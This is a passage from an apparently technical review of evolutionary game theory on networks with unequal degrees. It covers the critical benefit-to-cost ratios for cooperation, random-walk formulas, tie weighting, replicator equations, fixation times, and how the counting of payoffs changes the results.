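Very small networks often rule cooperation out. Of the six connected networks with four players, only the line has a positive threshold. The threshold is positive for 43 of the 112 networks with six players and 400 of the 853 with seven.

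For three large human networks, Allen and colleagues report these values:

| Network | Players | Mean degree | (b/c)* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family, friends and co-workers in the Framingham Heart Study | 5,253 | 6.5 | 7.96 |
| Facebook friends | 4,039 | 43.7 | 48.5 |
| Co-authors in general relativity and quantum cosmology | 4,159 | 6.5 | 6.6 |

The first and last have the same mean degree, yet the threshold is about 20 percent higher in the first.

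The results also depend on what the researcher counts as a link. Allen and colleagues looked at herds of Grevy's zebras and Asiatic wild asses. If every pair ever seen together counts equally, the networks are dense and behave like well-mixed populations. If preferred companions count for much more than occasional ones, selection can favour cooperation in the same herds.

Computing time used to limit this kind of survey. The standard method for solving the equations takes time proportional to N^6, where N is the number of players, so doubling the population multiplies the work by 64. Faster approximate solvers handled 1,000 players with four neighbours each in 12 seconds on a 2011 laptop, but the co-author network took 23 hours on a computing cluster. *Meeting times on graphs in near-cubic time* (2026) reduces the work to roughly N^3, so doubling the population multiplies it by about 8. The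 paper applies this method to eight Facebook networks with up to 2,312 players and mean degrees between 39 and 83. The meeting times need to be computed only once per network and can then be used to compare any number of games.

### A shortcut that needs only m1 and m2

Fotouhi and colleagues replaced the equations with a simple approximation. Their starting point is an exact identity for the times τ_i that two walks from the same place take to meet again:

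sum of k_i² × τ_i = N² × m1².

The approximation is to give every player the same τ_i. The left side is then N × m2 × τ, so τ = N m1²/m2. This is the effective population size N_eff, which the voter model also produced. The sum of π_i p_i is exactly 1/m1 on every network, because each player contributes 1/k to the p_i of each of its k neighbours' links, which adds up to N over the network. Putting both into the exact formula gives

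(b/c)* ≈ (N_eff − 2) / (N_eff/m1 − 2) = (N − 2m2/m1²) / (N/m1 − 2m2/m1²).

This is Chen's formula for equal degrees, with the mean degree in place of k and the effective population size in place of N. In this approximation, unequal degrees raise the threshold only by reducing the effective population size.

In the two-degree example, N_eff is about 69 and the critical ratio is 7.05. If all 100 players had six neighbours, the ratio would be 6.68. With the same mix of two degrees but 1,000 players, it falls to 6.09, and it approaches m1 = 6 as the population grows. For averaged payoffs, the threshold of a large random network is therefore much closer to Li and colleagues' value, m1, than to Konno's, m2/m1.

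The denominator reaches zero when the neighbour degree m2/m1 equals N/2. Above that point, selection never favours cooperation. On a star, the neighbour degree is N/2, so the shortcut correctly gives an infinite threshold. On a large random network where each pair of players has a link with probability p, the neighbour degree reaches N/2 at p = ½, and exact calculations agree with this limit.

Fotouhi and colleagues tested the approximation on networks whose players link more often within groups than between them. In their example, the error was below 1 percent for networks of 40 or more players. They also compared the approximation with the exact threshold on ten families of networks, seven of which have a few players with very many links. They used 10,000 networks of 100 to 500 players from each family, and the ratio of approximate to exact values was concentrated tightly around 1.

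The formula is also accurate on the smallest examples, giving the exact value of 4 for the line of four and 3.0 for the two six-player networks whose exact values are 3.02 and 3.11. It is less accurate on joined stars, giving 3 instead of 5/2 for two large stars and 2 instead of 3/2 for very many. Hubs and outer players in joined stars have very different values of τ_i and p_i, so treating τ_i as the same for all players is a poor approximation.

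Real networks can also depart from the shortcut. It would give 7.96 for the Framingham network only if the neighbour degree were about 550, which is hard to believe for family, friends and co-workers. Most of the gap between 6.5 and 7.96 probably comes from how the links are arranged, for example in families and workplaces where everyone knows everyone else.

### Joining groups that block cooperation

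Because of the limit at N/2, linking two groups can let selection favour cooperation even when it never does so in either group alone. Take two groups of 50 in which each pair within a group has a link with probability 0.8. Each player has about 39 neighbours, far more than half of its group, so selection never favours cooperation in a single group. A few links between the groups barely change anyone's degree but double the population, so the neighbour degree is now below N/2 and the threshold becomes positive. The shortcut gives a threshold of about 200 for two groups of 50 sparsely linked to each other, and 33 for four groups of 25 with the same density of links. The effect disappears when the link probability between groups exceeds about 0.2 for two groups or 0.4 for four.

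Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues (2018), in *Conjoining uncooperative societies facilitates evolution of cooperation*, used the exact theory to see how much the manner of joining matters. They took two groups of n players, with everyone in a group linked to everyone else in it, and found these thresholds for large n:

| Connection between the groups | (b/c)* | For n = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| One link | n² | 2,500 |
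| One intermediary | (2/5) × n² | 1,000 |
| Two intermediaries in a row | 4n | 200 |

Thresholds this high are of little practical use, but a single group has no positive threshold. Joining stars gives much lower thresholds. If two large stars are linked at their hubs and one has α times as many outer players as the other, the threshold is (8 + α + 1/α)/4. It is lowest for equal stars, at 5/2, and rises to about 4.5 if one is ten times as large as the other.

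A more realistic structure has a small core of well-connected players and a large periphery. The core players are all linked to one another and to every peripheral player, while peripheral players are linked only to the core. A single network of this kind never favours cooperation, but two joined by a link between their cores have a threshold of 4n_c − 3/2, where n_c is the size of each core. The size of the periphery does not affect this threshold as long as the periphery is much larger than the core. With ten players in each core, the threshold is 38.5. With one, each network is a star and the threshold is again 5/2.

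The same pattern appears in less regular networks. In a random network of 100 players with very uneven degrees and communities of 10, 23 and 67, only the largest community had a positive threshold on its own, about 99, while the whole network had a threshold of about 35. In several friendship networks, including two school classes and Zachary's karate club, the whole network also favoured cooperation more than its separate communities did. If both parts already favour cooperation, joining them sometimes makes the combined network favour it less strongly, although the paper found no case in which joining blocked cooperation altogether.

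### Ties of different strength

The exact theory also works when some ties are stronger than others. The strength of a tie then determines how often two players meet and how likely one is to copy the other, and random walkers follow strong ties more often. If each player's tie to one partner is much stronger than all their other ties, the p_i and the critical ratio both approach 1, so selection favours almost any help that gives the recipient more than the helper loses.

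*Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks* looks for tie strengths that would help cooperation on a network whose links are fixed. The paper extends Fotouhi and colleagues' shortcut to weighted ties by replacing N/m1 with N times the average of the p_i over link ends. To raise that average, it makes each tie's strength proportional to 1/(k × l), where k and l are the numbers of neighbours of the players at its two ends. This makes ties between poorly connected players strong and ties between hubs weak.

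In the two-degree example, the weighting makes a link between two players with two neighbours each 25 times as strong as a link between two players with ten each. The formula then gives a critical ratio of about 2.7, compared with 7.05 when all links are equally strong. The paper reports a similar drop for Zachary's karate club, from 7.35 to 3.68. Among about 30,000 artificial networks of 100 players, the share with a positive threshold rose from 79 to 87 percent.

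In simulations with 100 players and a mean degree of about 4, thresholds rose with the spread of degrees when ties were equal, and scale-free networks had the highest. The new strengths reversed this order, giving scale-free networks lower thresholds than networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours. So unequal degrees need not hinder cooperation if the ties between poorly connected players are strong enough. The approximation was accurate to within about 5 percent for most distributions of tie strength, but was off by about 10 percent on some networks when a few ties were extremely strong.

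Tie strengths can also remove the effect of help. *Protected domains and cooperative invasion on weighted networks*, a 2026 paper, solves the case of a ring of four players whose ties have strengths 1, q, Q and q in order. When Q equals q², the condition depends only on the cost and not on the benefit b, as on a star.

### Groups and changing games

Many cooperative tasks involve more than two people. In a public goods game, each cooperator contributes to a common pool, which is multiplied by a factor r and shared equally among the group. *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks* lets every player host such a game with all its neighbours. The paper counts a network as favourable if cooperation can spread at some r below the mean group size, because when r exceeds the group size, players get back more than they contribute. Of the artificial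 networks, 42 percent were favourable when all ties were equal and 76 percent when tie strengths were proportional to 1/(k × l).

These figures come from the mean-field approximation because exact results for groups are much harder to compute. *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks* (2026) notes that finding the exact condition on uneven networks of groups requires solving about N^(L+1) equations, where N is the number of players and L is the order of the largest group. With 100 players and L = 4, that is about ten billion equations.

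The game may also change with the players' behaviour. For example, fishers who hold back may find larger stocks next season. Zhang and colleagues model this with two versions of the donation game. Two players' next encounter has the higher benefit b1 if both cooperated in the last one, and the lower benefit b2 otherwise. A defector who exploits a cooperator therefore tends to receive b2, while mutual cooperators receive b1. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Variable Games in Structured Populations* (Pi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers games that change for outside reasons, but only when all players have the same number of neighbours.

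With b1 larger than b2 by exactly the cost c, Zhang and colleagues obtain these thresholds for b1/c in the donation game:

| Network | One fixed game | Changing game |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-free network | 9.92 | 6.84 |
| Ceiling fan with many outer players | 8 | 5.6 |
| Two large stars joined at their hubs | 2.5 | 1.92 |

On the scale-free network, cooperation can succeed with b1 = 7 and b2 = 6, although neither benefit would be enough in a fixed game.

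In the snowdrift game the same rule hinders cooperation, raising the threshold from 1.13 to 1.52 on the ceiling fan and from 0.89 to 1.07 on the joined stars. A lone cooperator in the snowdrift game receives some of the benefit it creates, so moving to the poorer game lowers its payoff too. In the donation game a lone cooperator receives no benefit in either version, so the move does not lower its payoff.

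On a star, the threshold becomes finite if encounters are sometimes donation games and sometimes snowdrift games, with fixed probabilities. Zhang and colleagues describe their treatment of changing games as approximate because it replaces the changing payoffs with a single fixed payoff matrix, but their simulations on scale-free networks agreed closely with the predicted thresholds.

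## The stable mix of strategies when degrees differ

Fixation probabilities show which strategy selection favours, but in a snowdrift game a large population settles at a mixture of the two. On a network with equal degrees, the stable fraction of cooperators is higher than in a well-mixed population. Two equations extend this result to unequal degrees under death-birth updating, one for networks that link players without regard to degree and one for networks made of communities that each have their own degree. Neither derivation is rigorous, but we can check both equations against a theorem of Chen's that gives the form they should have.

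### What a network adds to the well-mixed equation

Chen's theorem describes how the degree-weighted frequency ω changes in a large population with averaged payoffs. Its constants come from the ancestry of three players: a competitor for a vacant place, a rival for the same place, and a partner from whom the competitor earns a payoff. If we trace their ancestors back, any two lines either meet soon, close to where they started, or wander so far that the two players' strategies are effectively independent. The contest depends on payoff only if the competitor and the rival have different strategies, which leaves three cases:

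- With probability u, only the competitor and its partner have a recent common ancestor. They have the same strategy, so an A competitor earns R and a B competitor earns P.
- With probability v, only the rival and the partner have one. The competitor then faces the other strategy, earning S if it plays A and T if it plays B.
- With probability s, all three lines are separate, and the partner plays A with chance ω, as in a well-mixed population.

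Apart from a constant that sets the speed, the result is

dω/dt = ω(1 − ω) × [(R − T)ω + (S − P)(1 − ω) + h],

h = [u(R − P) + v(S − T)] / s.

Ohtsuki and Nowak's equation for equal degrees has the same form, with u/s = 1/(k − 2) and v/s = 1/[(k + 1)(k − 2)]. On every network the theorem covers, the structure therefore adds the same amount to A's advantage at every mix of strategies. Unequal degrees can change the size of h, which moves a stable fraction or a tipping point, but a two-strategy game still has at most one such point.

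The equation also gives the structure coefficient σ a new use, because at ω = 1/2 the bracket is positive exactly when σR + S > T + σP. This condition determines whether A settles above or below one half in a snowdrift game, and on which side of one half the tipping point lies in a coordination game. Finding the exact position also requires knowing how three random walks meet.

Chen's theorem requires that no degree grow out of proportion to the average. A growing version of the two-degree example meets this condition, but a scale-free network with ever-larger hubs does not. The theorem also requires random walks to spread through the network quickly. They spread so slowly on large two-dimensional grids that the theorem applies there only when selection is too weak to change the strategies' shares.

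### Networks that link players at random

Sarkar's equation for general degree distributions gives h the value it would have if everyone had the mean degree m1. In the snowdrift game with R = 2, S = 1, T = 3 and P = 0, a mean degree of 6 gives h = 0.43 and a stable fraction of cooperators of 0.71, compared with 0.5 in a well-mixed population. The equation also covers populations in which neighbours swap places, which weakens clustering. If a fifth of all steps are swaps, the stable fraction falls to 0.67.

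The derivation's weak step is giving every competitor m1 partners, which makes its prediction for the two-degree example the same as for a network where everyone has 6 neighbours. For averaged payoffs, Chen's equation suggests that this prediction is not far off. In terms of his constants, the critical ratio of the donation game is (s + u + v)/(u − v), and in this snowdrift game h = 2(u − v)/s. Fotouhi and colleagues' shortcut gives a critical ratio of 6 for a very large two-degree network. If that is right, h is at least 0.4 and the stable fraction is at least 0.70, whatever the value of the remaining constant.

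The simulations add little support for the prediction. Sarkar used networks of 1,000 players with δ = 0.01, some with equal degrees and some scale-free. Each run lasted only 50 rounds and started near the share that the equation predicts for a mean degree of 6.5. By the same equation, selection would close only about a quarter of any gap between the starting share and the stable fraction in 50 rounds, while chance would typically move the share by about 0.1. Across the snowdrift games with birth-death and death-birth updating, about one run in five ended within 0.05 of the prediction. For each setting, the plots show the run closest to the prediction out of ten, along with the upper and lower extremes. A proper test would need much longer runs in larger populations, with starting shares far from the predicted one.

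### Communities that each have their own degree

*Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities*, by Daniele Cassese, covers a different kind of network, one divided into communities. Everyone in a community has the same number of neighbours, at least 3, and most links stay within communities. We can connect two communities without changing any degree by removing one link from each, then linking the two players who lost a neighbour in one community to the two in the other, one to one. Cassese considers the replicator equation a good approximation for networks of at least 100,000 players.

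The equation has a single share x for the whole population, and its h is the average of Ohtsuki and Nowak's values over all players:

h = sum over k of p(k) × h(k),

where p(k) is the share of players with degree k. Cassese applies it to the Hawk-Dove game, a form of the snowdrift game in which two players contest a prize b. Two doves share the prize, and a dove leaves it to a hawk. Two hawks fight, and the loser pays a cost c, so each earns (b − c)/2 on average. With b = 3 and c = 8, doves are the A players, and R = 1.5, S = 0, T = 3 and P = −2.5. In a well-mixed population, 5/8 of the players are doves.

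Cassese's example has communities of degrees 3, 4 and 7, for which h(k) is 3.25, 1.70 and 0.73. Doves take over completely if h is greater than T − R = 1.5. They therefore win if everyone has 3 or 4 neighbours, but make up only 81 percent if everyone has 7. For mixed networks, Cassese shows that doves take over if the average of k(k − 1)/(k + 1) is less than c/b, which is 8/3 here. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. With a third of the players at each degree, the average is 3.05, yet h is 1.89 and doves still take over. (The caption of the published figure has c/b = 3/8, but the well-mixed share of 5/8 in the same figure requires b/c = 3/8.)

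The averaging step has a flaw, which is visible in the preprint's fuller derivation. Each community's share changes at its own speed, which depends on k. The derivation multiplies the average speed by the average h, but it should average the products. Well-connected communities respond faster, because in sparse ones the neighbours of a vacant place more often all have the same strategy, and then payoff makes no difference. Well-connected communities also hold more of the link ends, and exchange between communities preserves the degree-weighted frequency rather than the plain share. With averaged payoffs, both corrections together give h(k) a weight proportional to

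p(k) × (k + 1)(k − 2)² / [k(k − 1)].

Suppose half the players have 3 neighbours and half have 7. The second community then has about seven times the weight of the first, and h is 1.04 instead of 1.99.

| Network | Stable share of doves |
|---|---|
| Well mixed | 0.63 |
| Everyone has 7 neighbours | 0.81 |
| Everyone has 5 neighbours | 0.92 |
| Half have 3 and half have 7, Cassese's equation | 1 |
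| Half have 3 and half have 7, corrected weights | 0.88 |

In this example, Cassese's equation gives more doves when degrees are unequal than when everyone has the mean degree of 5, while the corrected equation gives slightly fewer.

Both versions assume that all communities have the same share of doves. This requires the fraction of links that cross community borders to be well above δ, so that copying across borders evens out the shares faster than selection drives them apart. With far fewer such links, each community settles separately. In the example, doves take over the community of degree 3 and make up 81 percent of the other. The plain share of doves is then 90 percent, and their degree-weighted frequency is 86 percent.

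### Prisoner's dilemmas on the same networks

In the donation game, Cassese's equation compares b with an average of k × c in which each degree has a weight proportional to

p(k) × k / [(k + 1)(k − 2)].

These weights fall as k rises, so the critical ratio cannot exceed the mean degree. Cassese concludes that a benefit-to-cost ratio above the mean degree is sufficient for cooperation, and that unequal degrees help cooperation. One step of the preprint's proof is wrong, but the bound follows from the equation. The corrected weights, however, are proportional to p(k) × (k − 2)/(k − 1). The fraction rises with k, so the critical ratio cannot be below the mean degree.

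The gap is large when degrees differ widely. If half the players have 3 neighbours and half have 9, the mean degree is 6, as in the two-degree example. Cassese's equation gives a critical ratio of 3.88, and the corrected weights give 6.82. The exact random-walk formula also gives 6.82 for very large communities, provided walkers cross between communities long before they would otherwise meet. Cassese's conclusion that unequal degrees favour cooperation therefore does not hold here.

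For degrees of 3, 4 and 5 the difference is small. With b/c = 10/3, Cassese reports that cooperation prevails when the mean degree is below 10/3 and defection prevails when it is above, with a few mixtures near the boundary. His own equation puts the boundary at a mean degree between 3.48 and 3.70, depending on which communities are larger. The corrected weights put it between 3.24 and 3.27. Neither equation allows a stable mixture in the donation game, and Cassese doesn't explain the ones he reports. Shares change very slowly near the boundary, so a calculation that stopped too early could show a mixture.

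Mixtures are possible in other prisoner's dilemmas. Cassese gives an example with R = 8, S = 0, T = 10 and P = 1, and communities of degrees 3, 4 and 9. Defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so the two strategies coexist when h lies between 1 and 2. For these degrees, h(k) is 4.5, 2.5 and 0.86, so cooperation takes over if most players have few neighbours, and defection does if nearly everyone has nine. By Cassese's equation the mixture is always stable, because each strategy has the advantage when it is rarer than in the mixture. He nevertheless describes the mixture as unstable on some networks.

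### Tipping points depend on who starts with a strategy

In the earlier coordination game, two A players get a each and two B players get 2 each. When a = 2.8, the tipping point is 53 percent in a well-mixed population. Using h for a mean degree of 6 lowers it to 48 percent. When degrees differ, the 48 percent is a value of ω, not the plain share of A players.

In a very large version of the two-degree example, ω reaches 0.48 when A players make up 29 percent of the population, if they all have ten neighbours. If the poorly connected players adopt A first, all of them together bring ω only to 1/6, and A must reach 69 percent of the population to bring ω to 0.48. The share of A players evens out between the two groups long before payoff has much effect, so a convention that starts among well-connected players can win from a minority, while one that starts among poorly connected players can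 lose from a majority. In the snowdrift game, the population returns to the same stable fraction, so the starting positions affect only the path to it.

Cassese also studies this coordination game. In his equation, A needs less than half the population to win if a exceeds the average of (3k + 1)/(k + 1), a condition he checked numerically. With half the players at degree 3 and half at degree 9, that average is 2.65. The critical ratio of 6.82 gives σ = 1.34, which requires a to exceed 2.74 instead. If everyone had six neighbours, a would only have to exceed 2.71, so unequal degrees again make things slightly harder for the better convention.

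### Stable fractions under other update rules

Stronger claims that unequal degrees help cooperation come from models that use pairwise comparison rather than death-birth updating. In pairwise comparison, a player picks one random neighbour and copies it with a probability that rises with the neighbour's payoff minus its own. The player's own payoff affects whether it copies, unlike in death-birth updating.

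*Replicator dynamics on heterogeneous networks* (2025) derives a replicator equation for pairwise comparison under weak selection, with any number of strategies. Its altered payoffs depend on the mean and variance of the degrees. In the prisoner's dilemmas it studies, cooperation can resist invasion when the mean degree is low and the variance is high. Strongly unequal degrees can also help the convention that is better for everyone. Simulations on nearly regular, exponential and scale-free networks agreed well with the equation, which describes the population's short-run behaviour, before chance removes a strategy.

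A high variance has no such benefit in the death-birth results for averaged payoffs. The critical ratio stays close to the mean degree on large random networks and exceeds it in communities of different degrees. The contrast may depend on which players compete. Under death-birth updating, both competitors are neighbours of the same vacant place, so they tend to be equally well connected. Under pairwise comparison, a random player has m1 neighbours on average, while the neighbour it might copy has m2/m1. If payoffs accumulate, this difference in the number of neighbours directly affects the comparison.

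The spread of degrees had little effect under another updating rule, in which players switch to whichever strategy would currently give them a higher payoff. Cimini used this rule to calculate the stable share of cooperators in the best-shot game, where a player does best to cooperate only if no neighbour does. The results were similar for random and scale-free networks with the same mean degree, and they became more similar as the mean degree rose.

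### Predicting the mixture numerically

When selection is strong, ω no longer changes slowly compared with clustering, so the replicator equations no longer apply. Wang, Li and Wang (2023), in *High-Accuracy Approximation of Evolutionary Pairwise Games on Complex Networks*, instead track the share of players with each combination of strategy, degree and number of defecting neighbours. The two-degree example would have 28 combinations: 3 for each strategy at degree 2 and 11 for each strategy at degree 10. They use these shares to estimate what players and their neighbours earn, and from those earnings how often players move from one combination to another.

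The tests used pairwise comparison with accumulated payoffs on networks of 10,000 players, half of them cooperators at the start. On rings where everyone has the same degree, the method matched the simulated shares more closely than pair approximation, which usually predicted too many cooperators. In the snowdrift game, some of these rings ended with clearly fewer cooperators than a well-mixed population. On scale-free networks, the method predicted too few cooperators because it doesn't account for the large clusters that protect them.

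The same simulations show that strong selection can make strategy shares differ widely between degrees. In a prisoner's dilemma on a scale-free network with a mean degree of 4, cooperation fell for about ten generations and then slowly rose until nearly everyone cooperated. During the recovery, the best-connected players cooperated much more often than the rest, so the degree-weighted frequency of cooperators was higher than their plain share. Wang and colleagues' method reproduced this pattern, but pair approximation did not, and neither would an equation with a single share for all degrees.

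The same method could work for death-birth updating with different rates of change, but the rates would be harder to estimate because all the neighbours of a vacant place compete to fill it at once.

### How long a mixture lasts

Without mutation, one strategy eventually takes over any finite connected network, even in a snowdrift game, so a stable mix of strategies lasts a long time but not forever. *Public goods games on any population structure* notes that the share of cooperators may fluctuate for a very long time before one strategy takes over.

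Both strategies can persist indefinitely in an infinite population. *Evolutionary games on the lattice* (2015) proves this for death-birth updating on infinite lattices, where all degrees are equal. The strategies coexist if each does sufficiently better against the other than against itself and players interact over a long enough range. The range of games that allow coexistence shrinks when interactions are more local or the lattice has fewer dimensions.

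On finite networks, the time to fixation depends strongly on the spread of degrees. In *Metastability and anomalous fixation in evolutionary games on scale-free networks*, Assaf and Mobilia (2012) studied snowdrift games under link dynamics, not death-birth updating. Each step picks a random link. If the link joins a cooperator and a defector, one of them may reproduce, at a rate proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces the other. Fitness depends only on how the payoff from that encounter compares with an average payoff.

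Under this rule, the stable fraction is the same on the network as in a well-mixed population. In one example with 10,000 players and a stable fraction of 2/3, all players of above-average degree started as cooperators and everyone else as defectors. The plain and degree-weighted shares of cooperators quickly converged, then moved slowly towards 2/3.

The mixture then lasts for a time whose logarithm is proportional to

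s × N × m1 × m2 / m3,

where s is the selection strength and m3 is the average of k³. In a well-mixed population the logarithm is proportional to s × N. Hubs take part in many more updates than other players, which speeds up the approach to the mixture but also makes the random jumps around it larger. The larger jumps matter more. If the share of players with degree k falls off as k^(−2.5), the logarithm grows only as N^(1/3), so a thousandfold increase in the population multiplies it by 10 instead of 1,000. Assaf and Mobilia confirmed the pattern in simulations with 400 to 4,000 players and found the same kind of slower growth under several other update rules.

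If we ignore clustering, the mean-field equation gives a similar estimate for death-birth updating with averaged payoffs. Unequal degrees don't affect the average change in ω but make its random jumps larger, so the logarithm of the fixation time is proportional to δ times the effective population size N_eff. On the same scale-free networks, this logarithm therefore grows as N^(2/3), faster than under link dynamics but much slower than N.

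In the snowdrift game with a stable fraction of one half and a mean degree of 6, the logarithm of the fixation time is about 0.21 × δ × N_eff, leaving out factors that grow more slowly. With 100,000 players and δ = 0.001, fixation takes about a billion rounds if everyone has 6 neighbours, and about two million if half have 2 and half have 10. Clustering would shorten both times by moving the stable fraction closer to 1. With only 100 players and δ = 0.01, this estimate of the logarithm is about 0.14 in the two-degree example, so selection hardly delays fixation. In a population this small, fixation probabilities are a better guide to the outcome than the stable fraction.

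## How payoffs and costs are counted

Adding up payoffs and averaging them give the same critical ratio when everyone has the same number of neighbours, but can give very different ratios when degrees differ. With unequal degrees, the critical ratio can also change greatly depending on what a cooperator incurs a cost for. Whether unequal degrees help cooperation therefore has no general answer until both choices are specified.

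### Four ways to count

So far, a cooperator has paid c for each partner and given each partner b. Li and colleagues also study a cooperator that pays c once, however many partners it has, and divides a single benefit b equally among them. Either rule can be combined with averaged or accumulated payoffs, which makes four versions of the donation game.

The table shows how payoffs change in the two-degree example when a player switches from defection to cooperation, with b = 5 and c = 1. The neighbours' gain is the total across all neighbours, for a player with a typical mix of them. Multiplying an entry by δ gives the change in fitness.

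| Counting | Player with 10 neighbours: own loss | its neighbours' gain | Player with 2 neighbours: own loss | its neighbours' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated, cost per partner | 10 | 50 | 2 | 10 |
| Averaged, cost per partner | 1 | 8.33 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Accumulated, fixed cost | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Averaged, fixed cost | 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.83 |

With accumulated payoffs, every cooperator creates five units of benefit for each unit of cost. With averaged payoffs, the well-connected cooperator creates 8.33 and the poorly connected one 1.67. Averaging divides each benefit by the recipient's number of neighbours, so a benefit of 5 adds 2.5 to the payoff of a partner with two neighbours but only 0.5 to that of a partner with ten. It also divides the cooperator's own costs by its number of neighbours, which helps a player with ten neighbours most. Maciejewski and colleagues similarly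 say that everyone plays the same game at different rates when payoffs accumulate, but that players in different positions are in effect playing different games when payoffs are averaged.

### The exact condition for accumulated payoffs

The random-walk theory covers accumulated payoffs with one change. For each player i, take a rival at the end of a two-step random walk from i, and a random neighbour of i. Let C_i be the average coalescence time between i and the rival. Let H_i be the average coalescence time between the rival and the neighbour, minus the average between i and the neighbour. C_i measures how much of i's cost its rivals escape, and H_i measures how much more often i's neighbours share a strategy with i than with a rival. The critical ratio for averaged payoffs is then

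(b/c)* = [sum of k_i × C_i] / [sum of k_i × H_i],

where k_i is the degree of player i. For accumulated payoffs, the formula that Allen and colleagues derive becomes

(b/c)* = [sum of k_i² × C_i] / [sum of k_i² × H_i].

Accumulation therefore gives well-connected players more weight. This lowers the threshold if C_i/H_i is low for those players and raises it if C_i/H_i is high.

On two large stars joined at their hubs, C is 2 and H is 2 for a hub, while C is 8 and H is 2 for an outer player. Hubs hold half of the link ends, so averaged payoffs give hubs and outer players equal weight, and the threshold is (2 + 8)/(2 + 2) = 5/2, as found earlier. With accumulated payoffs, the hubs outweigh the outer players and the threshold approaches 2/2 = 1. It is 1.62 with 10 outer players on each star and 1.07 with 100. With 100, a cooperating hub competing to replace a defecting one has an accumulated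 payoff of nearly 100 × (b − c), compared with an averaged payoff of b − c, while its rivals have nothing in either case.

Communities with different degrees show the opposite effect. Suppose half the players live in communities where everyone has 3 neighbours and half in communities where everyone has 9. In large communities, C_i/H_i equals the degree, so cooperation is least advantageous for well-connected players. Accumulating payoffs raises the threshold from 6.82 to 8.04.

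Large random networks lie between these cases, and here the exact theory can settle the earlier disagreement about accumulated payoffs. Li and colleagues put the threshold at m1, and Konno put it at m2/m1. Suppose that everyone has many neighbours and that the degrees of linked players are uncorrelated. Two walkers starting at linked players with k and l neighbours will probably drift apart, unless the first move takes one of them straight to the other, which happens with probability ½(1/k + 1/l). Walkers that start two or three links apart are much less likely to meet soon. C_i is therefore about the same for everyone, and H_i is proportional to ½(1/k_i + 1/m1). Putting these into the two formulas gives m1 for averaged payoffs and

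(b/c)* ≈ 2 / (1/m1 + m1/m2)

for accumulated payoffs. This is the harmonic mean of the two disputed values, meaning the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals.

If half the players have 20 neighbours and half have 100, Li and colleagues' threshold is 60, Konno's is 86.7 and the formula gives about 71. In the two-degree example the formula would give 7.1, though two neighbours are too few for the approximation to be reliable. Konno was right that a wider spread of degrees raises the threshold for accumulated payoffs. But by this formula the threshold never exceeds twice the mean degree (2 × m1), however large m2 becomes. Very large hubs would make the assumption of uncorrelated degrees less accurate, so this limit may not hold exactly on scale-free networks.

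### A lower threshold can come with weaker selection

McAvoy and Allen derive the same condition for accumulated payoffs and extend it to any starting arrangement of cooperators. They also warn against ranking networks by critical ratio alone. They compare two uneven networks of 50 players with b = 10 and c = 1, so b/c is above the critical ratio of both. They find that selection raises a cooperator's fixation probability more on the network with the higher critical ratio.

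This can happen because the game contributes δ × (Yb − Xc) to the fixation probability, where X and Y depend on the network. The critical ratio is X/Y, but once b is well above the threshold, the size of Y matters more than the ratio.

Two joined stars with 10 outer players each (22 players in total) have a critical benefit-to-cost ratio of 1.62 with accumulated payoffs, while a ring of 22 players has a ratio of 2.22. At b = 2 and c = 1, selection therefore favours cooperation on the stars but opposes it on the ring. When the benefit is large, the ring is better for cooperation. At b = 10 and δ = 0.001, a randomly placed cooperator has a 4.86 percent chance of taking over on the ring and a 4.71 percent chance on the stars, compared with 4.55 percent without selection.

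### One fixed cost, one shared benefit

When a cooperator pays a single cost and its partners share a single benefit, Li and colleagues find that selection favours cooperation if b/c exceeds the harmonic mean of the degrees. In the two-degree example, the average of 1/2 and 1/10 is 0.3, so the threshold is 1/0.3 = 3.33, compared with 6 when the cooperator pays for each partner. The harmonic mean is below the ordinary mean unless all degrees are equal. Li and colleagues conclude that unequal degrees make this kind of cooperation easier.

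Payoffs accumulate here, so the change in the cost rule alone causes the difference. Poorly connected players, who have two partners, now give each partner b/2 instead of b and incur a total cost of c instead of 2c. Well-connected players, who have ten, give each partner b/10 and incur a total cost of c instead of 10c.

Li and colleagues checked the prediction on two small-world networks (rings with some links rewired at random), a random network and a scale-free network, using three mean degrees for each. They started with one cooperator and varied b/c. On the scale-free network, they used weaker selection to keep the hubs' payoffs small. The fixation probabilities agreed well with a threshold at the harmonic mean.

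The exact theory supports the result in some cases but not as a general rule. Their threshold corresponds to valuing a cooperator's extra helper at b times the average of 1/k over all players. A partner at the end of a link is usually better connected than that, and the average gift over link ends is only b/m1, which would put the threshold back at the mean degree. Two other effects push it down again. Players resemble their poorly connected neighbours most, and those neighbours make the largest gifts. Hubs also collect many gifts at once. For large random networks with many neighbours per player, the approximation used above gives

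(b/c)* ≈ 2m1 / [1 + m2/(m1 × h)],

where h is the harmonic mean. If half the players have one degree and half have another, this is exactly h. With two degrees in other proportions, it is lower than h if the well-connected players are the minority and higher if they are the majority. If nine tenths of the players have 20 neighbours and one tenth have 200, the harmonic mean is 22, but the formula gives about 12.

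The next table applies all four ways of counting to three networks. The first network is a very large random one, and its values are approximate. The last row gives the threshold if everyone had the mean degree.

| Counting | Random: half have 20 neighbours, half have 100 | Communities: half have 3, half have 9 | Two joined stars with 100 outer players each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged, cost per partner | 60 | 6.82 | 2.52 |
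| Accumulated, cost per partner | 71 | 8.04 | 1.07 |
| Averaged, fixed cost | 43 | 5.21 | 3.95 |
| Accumulated, fixed cost | 33 | 6.82 | 0.05 |
| Equal degrees, any counting | 60 | 6 | 2.02 |

On the random network, unequal degrees can raise the threshold, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending only on how payoffs and costs are counted. Which way of counting most favors cooperation also differs between networks. With a fixed cost, accumulating payoffs helps cooperation on the random network but hurts it in the communities. Even the harmonic mean can be far from the exact value when linked players differ systematically in degree. It is 4.5 for the communities, where the exact value is 6.82, and about 1 for the joined stars, where the exact value is 0.05.

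A single star is an exception because its outer players still compete only on cost, so no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation under any of the four rules.

### When cooperation spreads at a loss

A critical ratio of 0.05 means that selection can favour cooperation even when it costs more than it gives. For example, if c = 1 and b = 0.1 on the two joined stars, with accumulated payoffs and a fixed cost, each act of cooperation costs ten times as much as it gives. With δ = 0.01, a randomly placed cooperator still has about a 0.507 percent chance of taking over, compared with 0.495 percent without selection.

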